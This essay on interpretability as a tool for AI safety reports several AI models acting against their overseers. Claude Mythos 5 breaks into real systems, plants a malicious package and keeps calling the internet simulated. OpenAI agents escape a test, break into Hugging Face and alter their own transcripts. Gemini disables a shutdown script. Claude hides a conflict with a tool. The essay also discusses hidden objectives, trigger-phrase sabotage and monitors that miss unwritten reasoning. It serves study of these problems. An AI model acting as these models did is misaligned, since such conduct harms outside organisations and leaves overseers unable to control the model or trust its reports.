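Comparing features works well if the autoencoder has a feature for the right concept. Another approach is to train a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, did this with a copy of the model under study. The copy, or oracle, receives a written question with placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the activations they want to understand at those positions:

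h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's activation at a placeholder, v is the activation under study, and the bars mean length. The formula rescales v to the length of h, then adds it to h. For example, if h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 2), the formula adds (0, 5) to h, and the result is (3, 9).

The oracle trained on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, it answered questions about instructions the model had received. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a movie review was positive. In the rest, it predicted the words just before or after the activations. The researchers knew the right answer in every case.

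They then tested the oracle on models with secrets, although its training had not included activations from any model with extra training. In one test, a model gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, a model followed hidden instructions written in a simple code. The oracle's accuracy was 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of this kind.

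They also tested the oracle on models trained to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. They gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after this training, and an AI auditor used its answers to guess what had changed. The auditor scored about 2 out of 5, the same as with an older method. That score meant it had identified the subject of the training, such as risky finance, but hadn't recognized that anything was wrong with the model. Most of these models weren't broadly misaligned, so a higher score may not have been possible.

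These answers are hypotheses, and many are wrong. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses when it has little information, because nobody trained it to express uncertainty. It also doesn't reveal the mechanism, since it is another large network that produces an answer without showing how it got there.

Even an oracle's correct answer may not come from what the model was computing. The oracle might use an activation to reconstruct the surrounding text, and then answer as any reader of that text would. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, call this text inversion. To discourage it, they split a model's written reasoning in two and trained the oracle on questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first. This made the oracle's answers more specific. They also released a benchmark, AObench, on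 which their full set of changes raised the score from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

One simple check is to ask the same question several times. In the secret-word game, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues then asked ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight agreed. Of the accepted answers, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases reached that level of agreement. Out of 1,000 cases, this would leave about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, compared with 466 right and 534 wrong without the check. Agreement makes an answer more believable, but an oracle can repeat the same mistake.

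An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also hard to interpret, because the model's activations may still represent it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

### Explanations that can rebuild an activation

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and using one requires an investigator to think of the right question. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, require neither. Each consists of two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a few short passages of text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. As in a sparse autoencoder, training reduces the reconstruction error. If the text leaves out something important about the activation, the second copy usually can't restore it.

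The explanations were nonsense at first, so the researchers trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then used reinforcement learning to reward explanations that led to better reconstructions. The finished autoencoders recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

The training does not reward explanations for being true, or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code that looked like English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the information was mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

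The explanations still contain many false statements. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too unreliable to determine whether a particular claim was true.

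All these checks test claims about the text, which a person can read. No one can read what a model was "thinking" in the same way, so claims about its reasoning need a different test. The researchers can edit an explanation, rebuild an activation from each version, and steer the model with the difference. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse. Steering changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, but it might only have made the word "mouse" more likely.

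Another experiment avoids that problem. A message told Claude that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. Claude usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the explanation so that even numbers earned a penalty, and Claude gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random direction. This suggests that the explanation captured a belief that affected Claude's choice. The behavior was fragile, though, and they couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

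The method also helped Anthropic investigate why Claude unexpectedly replied in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before Claude wrote any, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious clue. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. The explanations led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in its original language, and they later found examples like this.

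In one case the researchers could also trace part of the process. They gave Claude an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's explanations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this, since Claude drew on both numbers but more strongly on the one it had already computed. Signs of deception appeared only as Claude wrote the answer, so the researchers doubted that it had planned to deceive. The autoencoder helped the researchers decide where to look, but they needed a circuit method to show how the two numbers influenced the answer.

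### The hidden objective again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model trained on the fake Oxford paper. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the original game. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor found the hidden motivation 12–15% of the time when it could read these explanations but not the model's training data. Without the explanations, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

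In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the explanations of the model's activations, and found a phrase such as "known reward model biases". The explanations mainly helped the auditor connect a habit it had already seen to the reason for it, which is the harder part of the game. They didn't help it find many more odd habits.

The improvement is real, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time, and it had two advantages. The autoencoder began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights contained some knowledge of the fake documents. The autoencoder may have taken part of the answer from its weights instead of from the activations. Researchers also knew from earlier work which layer to examine, which investigators of a new model wouldn't know. The choice matters because autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned specific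 biases but not the idea that connected them.

Another limit is that each activation takes about 500 tokens to explain, so explaining every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens becomes impractical. Investigators have to choose which parts to examine and may miss the ones that matter.

### Did Claude believe the internet was fake?

Real incidents, unlike auditing games, usually have no known answer. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case and revised its view of the first three. It had accepted that the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, but now thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote.

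In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 was told to break into a fictional company's system and find a piece of secret information. It was also told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude then used login details leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, it wrote that the internet was simulated.

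Much of the evidence against taking this at face value came from experiments that didn't look inside the model. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, Claude had clearly treated evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also edited the transcript just before Claude committed to uploading the package, and let Claude continue from there. Adding signs that the internet was real raised how often Claude acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, much as before. Claude abandoned its original upload route in every run only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet. In 22% of those runs, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package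 instead.

So Claude could recognize the evidence, and accepting that the internet might be real was not enough to stop it. This doesn't show whether it had unwritten doubts during the incident, and internal tools are better suited to finding out.

Anthropic used two coarse tools. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6% of tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. With the natural language autoencoder, Anthropic found signs that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions (19%) in which Claude had called it simulated.

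These results are consistent with unspoken doubt, but they are weak. The difference in the first is small, and the second would be easier to interpret if compared with the rate from a test that really was simulated. Anthropic calls the internal evidence inconclusive on its own. It trusts Claude's written reasoning and answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

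The evidence that Claude was making excuses is even harder to interpret. When researchers interrupted it to ask about possible harm, it often replied that everything was simulated. In 103 of 2,430 such replies (4%), the autoencoder repeatedly produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". These descriptions could mean that Claude wanted to continue and was looking for a reason, or they might only summarize the text, since Claude was writing an argument that its actions were harmless.

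For comparison, Anthropic tested an internal research model that had also broken into an outside system. The researchers asked whether it would continue if it knew the target was real. In 210 replies it said it would not, but carried on anyway, and 10 of these showed a stable sign of rationalization. Replies in which it accepted that the target was real and stopped showed no reliable sign. We would expect this difference if the tool detects hidden motives, but also if it summarizes the text, because a reply that ends the attack contains no argument for continuing it.

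The internal evidence therefore supported a hypothesis but did not confirm it. Anthropic changed what Claude read, which tested how it responded to evidence. To find out whether unspoken doubts affected its actions, researchers would have to change the activations that seem to represent those doubts.

Anthropic also searched Claude's training for the cause but found no single cause. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in training but didn't become more common as it went on. Some training tasks used fake websites, where Claude was right to conclude that its surroundings were simulated. This may have made it too ready to conclude the same elsewhere.

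The clearest result came from training two versions of Mythos 5 from the same midpoint. The version that received more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic concluded that leaving some of these tasks out of the released model's training probably contributed to its behavior. This gives Anthropic something to change in future models, but it doesn't explain how Claude came to dismiss the evidence it had.

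## Which safety questions need mechanistic detail?

Safety questions differ greatly in how much understanding they require, and sorting them accordingly makes the arguments about interpretability easier to judge. For example, Anthropic may have learned enough about Mythos 5 to improve the next model's training, but it would need to know much more to promise that no future Claude will break into real systems.

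| Question | Example | What would answer it | Mechanistic detail needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a known problem present now? | Is this user asking for help with a cyberattack? | A detector with measured error rates on similar cases | Little or none |
| What caused this act? | Did the agent break in knowingly or out of confusion? | Changing the suspected cause to see whether the act changes | Enough to separate the rival explanations |
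| Will training generalize? | Will a model that is honest in chats stay honest when it runs a company's servers? | Predictions that hold in situations unlike the training | Enough to separate rules that fit the training equally well |
| Is any dangerous tendency absent? | Is there no input that would make the model sabotage its overseers? | An account that covers every input | A great deal, with no important gaps |

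### A known problem or a particular act

A known problem is the easiest case because researchers can collect examples of it. They can train a probe on attacks and harmless requests, count its mistakes on new examples, and decide whether the error rate is acceptable. Doctors use blood tests the same way, sometimes without knowing why a marker rises. Researchers still have to keep checking that real requests resemble the ones they tested.

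How much mechanistic detail we need to explain a particular act depends on which explanations are competing. Smith, Nanda and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability group, investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown. The model was solving a series of math problems and had been told that the machine would shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after the researchers asked it to allow the shutdown. It might have been protecting itself or confused about which instruction took priority.

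Gemini's written reasoning suggested that it was confused. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This let them distinguish the two explanations without examining the model's internals.

That approach depends on having honest written reasoning and a model that researchers can run again. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how two outside AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident, spending six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had researched how to fake or delete their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small successful alterations. The investigators couldn't query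 the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

Henry uses the case to argue for reading what models compute as well as what they write. Internal readings would have given the investigators a second source of evidence, which might have been useful even if it was coarse. But such readings are only hints, as they were in the Mythos 5 investigation, and investigators can't test them without running the model again.

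### Will good behavior carry over?

Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue. Developers can't safely test a model in such situations, so they have to train and test it on safe inputs and hope that its good behavior carries over.

This question can therefore remain open even when a model does well on everything researchers can observe. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

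Some of what researchers need to know about training may not require any detail about neurons. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts. A toy calculation shows how an account at this level could work. Suppose 10% of a model's answers flatter the user, and each round of training favors flattering answers by a factor of 1.2. After one round, the share is

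(0.10 × 1.2) / (0.10 × 1.2 + 0.90) ≈ 11.8%

After ten rounds it is about 41%. The calculation predicts a change in the model's character and identifies the pressure that causes it, without referring to the model's weights.

But it predicts only how common flattery becomes in situations like those in training. Suppose one model has learned "be honest" and another has learned "be honest when someone might check". If every training example is one that someone might check, the two models behave identically throughout training, so counting honest answers won't distinguish them. Researchers would need to create a situation where the rules lead to different behavior, or find out which rule the model uses. Suppressing a model's recognition of tests is a coarse way to create such a situation. It may be enough if the hidden rule depends on that recognition, but researchers have to think of the right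 rule to test.

### What 10,000 clean tests establish

The last question in the table is much harder because it covers inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests and the model never does anything dangerous. If the model fails at rate p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

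(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 10,000 tests, p is about 0.0003, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.03%. If the model has 10 million conversations a day, this still allows for up to 3,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

Even this limit relies on generous assumptions:

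- **The tests differ from one another.** If the 10,000 tests are rewordings of 100 scenarios, and the model treats every version of a scenario the same way, the company has really run 100 tests. The limit rises to about 3%.
- **The grader catches every failure.** If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 0.06%.
- **The tests resemble real use.** If the model can tell that it is in a test and behaves better as a result, the limit applies only to its behavior in tests.

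A low average failure rate can also hide a failure that always occurs under specific conditions. Suppose a model sabotages code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in one prompt in a million. Anyone who knows the phrase can trigger the sabotage every time, but a test of 10,000 randomly chosen prompts has about a 1% chance of including it.

Developers therefore search for bad inputs as well as sampling ordinary ones. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of building an internal method that could find at least as many serious ways around its safeguards as the hundreds of people rewarded for finding them through its bug bounty program. The company announced in October 2026 that it had met the goal with an automated system, which it compared with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. This is a demanding standard, and a good search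 is far more likely than random prompts to find a rare failure. But comparing two searches doesn't measure how many failures both missed.

### Looking inside for something that isn't there

Tools that examine a model's internals could help show that a harmful behavior is absent, because the model's weights are the same for every input. If a model sabotages code after a rare phrase, that behavior must depend on those weights, which can be examined even when nobody has typed the phrase. However, finding nothing is reassuring only if the tool would probably have found a problem had there been one.

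Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a hidden goal. It uses a tool that would reveal such a goal 15% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's auditor did in the game with the fake Oxford paper. To keep things simple, suppose the tool never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal becomes

(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 8.6%

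So the clean result hardly changes the chance that the model has the goal. With a tool that would reveal the goal 95% of the time, a clean result would lower that chance to about 0.6%. But researchers can measure a tool's success rate only on problems they know about, usually ones they planted. The rate may be much lower for a kind of problem nobody thought to plant.

Mechanistic detail can show that a model still has knowledge it appears to have lost. Shone and Dunlap studied methods for making models forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The resulting models scored worse on questions about it, but most of the methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining neurons helped to show how. The methods whose effects generalized appeared to work like a backdoor, a mechanism that changes a model's behavior in response to a certain kind of input.

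In that case, detail revealed that something was present, but an account must also be complete to show that something is absent. If researchers fully understood 95% of a model's parts and found nothing dangerous, a dangerous tendency could still lie in the other 5%, or arise from a combination of individually harmless parts. A detailed but incomplete account may therefore be no better than a coarse detector for showing that a model has no such tendency.

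### The case for starting at the top

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that a complete account is possible. They argue that AI models are complex systems, with countless weak connections among their many parts, and that scientists usually study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the air, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons.

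Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that a readable explanation of a leading model must leave things out. The model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can work with an explanation of perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, the model itself could probably be far smaller. They expect a readable explanation to omit the rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, which are often the cases in which a system becomes dangerous.

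Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the field's record as evidence for this. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that the highlights barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values, so the maps could hardly have been showing what the model had learned. In 2021, researchers found that a BERT neuron that responded to a clear pattern in one data set responded to quite different sentences in another. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather put resources into representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop and which works with directions instead of circuits.

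But the compression argument also counts against those directions, because any short description of a large model can lose rare cases, whatever level it describes. In a model whose residual stream has 8,000 numbers, an honesty direction takes up about 16 kilobytes and leaves out far more than a circuit diagram would. Coarse tools have had trouble with unusual cases. Google DeepMind's probe, for example, missed 42% of the attacks disguised as stories.

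The argument also doesn't apply to explanations of a single behavior. A short account of why Gemini resisted shutdown doesn't imply that a paragraph could describe the whole model. Meteorologists do use mechanism. They divide the atmosphere into blocks and use the laws of physics to calculate how each block affects its neighbors. This method is closer to a mesoscale mechanism than to a description of the weather as a whole.

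*The limited upside of interpretability*, an online essay from 2022, makes the more radical argument that some systems may be computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can predict what they will do faster than running them. If advanced AI is like this, studying its circuits won't reveal in advance how it will act. Coarse models may still make reliable but limited predictions in new conditions. For example, an ecologist might be able to predict the overall mix of trees in a forest but not which species will fill a particular gap.

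A coarse safety question may need detailed evidence to answer. In a reply to the essay, a commenter pointed out that detailed knowledge can support a coarse prediction. Nobody can predict each move of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might discover that a model checks whether it is being tested and that the result affects much of what it does. They still couldn't predict its next sentence, but they would know not to trust its test results.

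### The case for racing toward detail

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that it is worth racing to understand models in detail. He compares training a model to growing a plant, since developers choose the conditions but can't predict the exact structure that results. Because they don't understand this structure, they can't confidently predict dangerous behavior or rule it out.

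Amodei's best argument is about deception. A model that is good at deceiving people will behave well whenever they check, so more behavioral tests may not expose it. He compares this to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Examining the model's internals might catch deceptive reasoning directly, and might also persuade people who find theoretical warnings about deception unconvincing. To prevent misuse, he hopes that understanding a model's internals could let developers block all jailbreaks systematically, instead of finding them one at a time.

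He wants an "MRI for AI", a test likely to reveal many kinds of problems. He said he would bet strongly that it would exist within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He worried that extremely powerful AI could arrive first, and he supported limits on chip exports to China partly because a lead of one or two years might give interpretability time to catch up.

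Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that a real MRI scan is a coarse tool. It can show which brain areas are active during a task but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron, so they think the comparison supports studying models from the top down. They're right about the scan, but Amodei's main difficulty is reliability. Either kind of examination has to find most of a model's problems, and the auditor in Anthropic's game is far from doing that, so the 2027 goal looks very ambitious. It is too early to judge Amodei's longer forecast, which runs to between 2030 and 2035.

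### The case for useful partial understanding

By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability group had decided it could reduce risk without near-complete understanding. It was disappointed with the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including its own, and found that most techniques worked poorly on large models, long reasoning and agents in complex environments. Nanda, who leads the group, had once hoped for much more but now considers the most ambitious vision "probably dead", according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

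The group recommends measuring progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal and give clear feedback. Smith and colleagues explain why by describing their work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They tracked how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations using few features. The scores improved, but the researchers couldn't say what a lower error meant or how low it needed to be. They learned much more by testing whether the features made better detectors, and found that on the whole the features did not.

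In a separate article, the Google DeepMind group explains which safety questions it thinks this approach can answer. The group considers interpretability good for qualitative insights but not for complete or precise explanations, so it chose aims that don't depend on completeness. When a model does something harmful, for example, researchers can gather evidence about whether it was scheming or confused. The group calls this "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". In the table's terms, it concentrates on known problems and particular acts, and doesn't try to prove that no dangerous tendency exists.

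Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a method can succeed on a proxy task and still fail at the real goal. For example, a lie detector that recognizes only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test and miss real deception. They advise researchers to keep asking how the task and the goal could differ in this way. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique from 2026, is more pessimistic and argues that when a field pursues both understanding and better scores, the pursuit of scores comes to dominate.

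The group's answer is to measure understanding with proxy tasks, such as finding a hidden goal or correctly predicting which change to a prompt will stop a behavior. This is a good answer for the first three questions in the table. For absence, there is no complete answer key to score against, so a proxy task can show only how well a tool finds the problems the task's designers chose.

Another objection is that important discoveries rarely come from working backward from a practical goal. One commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. Smith and colleagues concede that this objection might be right and want some researchers to follow their curiosity, but they expect that too many already do, because researchers enjoy that work most. Their claim is about what the next researcher should do, so a few groups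 could still pursue full understanding.

### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from pursuing full understanding. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, as well as studies of model cognition at several levels of abstraction.

One reason is that models may be getting harder to monitor from outside. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Models' written reasoning has been an especially useful source of this evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Mikulik and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring it as a promising but imperfect, and possibly fragile, way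 to spot an intention to misbehave.

Recent results suggest that they were right. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their thinking without writing it out, monitors that read text will miss more of it, and developers will need tools that read activations.

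The other reasons come from questions Anthropic now has to answer. After its models broke into real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, people wanted to know what the models had been "thinking" and what had driven their choices. Anthropic also needs to predict how training will affect a model's behavior in new situations. It needs these answers before it has a complete account of the network.

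The argument is persuasive about urgency, but it creates a problem for the new tools. Researchers often check internal readings against what a model writes, and in the Mythos 5 investigation Anthropic trusted the written evidence more. If written reasoning becomes less informative, researchers will rely more on internal readings, but one of the main ways to check those readings will be weaker. They could compensate by changing the activations and measuring the effects. That would require at least some knowledge of mechanism, so the team may still need part of its old program to make the new one reliable.

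### Those who still want the whole mechanism

Lindsey and Nanda both contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025), a paper on what the field had yet to solve. Their teams have since moved away from full reverse-engineering, but others, most prominently Goodfire, are pursuing it. Cammarata's claim that neurons are already clean would make the job easier if it holds up. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

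The best reason to continue is that a complete account of the network might answer the question about absence, which no amount of testing can. Google DeepMind's group doesn't rule out success with more time and investment, but it objects that nobody knows how long this would take and that developers are releasing powerful models now.

A formal guarantee would go further by proving that a network can't do something. The earlier readout for French has the score 2x₁ − x₂ − 4. If someone proved that in a certain network x₁ is never above 2 and x₂ is never below 1, the score could never exceed 4 − 1 − 4 = −1. The readout would then never output "French" for any possible text, which 10,000 tests couldn't establish.

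In a large network, such limits quickly become too loose. Suppose x is between 0 and 1, and one part of the network adds x to a total while another subtracts it. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks only the range of each part gives a range of −1 to 1. Over many layers, this slack can grow until the proof allows almost any output. Tracking how the parts depend on one another would tighten the limits, and this requires a detailed understanding of the mechanism.

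Someone also has to state precisely what the network must never do. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page features work in which language models make it feasible to formally verify ordinary software at a much larger scale. Programmers can define a memory error exactly, so a computer can check a proof that a program never causes one, but nobody has an equally exact definition of deceiving a user or undermining oversight. Guaranteeing a narrower property, such as never sending data to an unapproved address, is more realistic and could still be valuable.

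### What the disagreement turns on

Much depends on how quickly AI can do the research. Amodei expected a model to contain millions of circuits and wanted to automate the search for them, and Google DeepMind also wants AI agents to take over interpretability work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence of what AI can do. In the study, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. They also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

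However, the agents could measure their progress against benchmarks. Chen and colleagues note that automation is riskier when people can't easily judge the results, because mistakes may go unnoticed. The results of explaining a whole network are mostly hard to judge. Automated research will therefore probably speed up work on coarse tools for known problems first. It could also speed up mechanistic work where a computer can score an explanation, as in Tigges and colleagues' tests of neuron descriptions.

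People also disagree about whether coarse findings hold in new situations. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect high-level patterns to be the most stable, and there are examples in physics and ecology. But Hewitt's steering vectors had unpredictable effects at different strengths, and probes have failed on disguised attacks. Detailed accounts haven't clearly done better, since the GPT-2 circuit for choosing names worked on sentences where its description implied that it should fail. A fair comparison would have researchers with coarse tools and researchers with circuit tools predict the same model's behavior in situations neither group had seen.

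The deepest disagreement is about how much assurance is required. In the discussion below the Google DeepMind group's post, one commenter complained that whole areas of AI safety no longer aspire to solve misalignment. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that these could reduce the risk substantially. A monitor that catches three-quarters of dangerous actions is a major success for someone who wants to lower the chance of disaster, but it is nowhere near enough for someone who thinks that a single failure could be catastrophic and that a capable model would look for actions the monitor misses.
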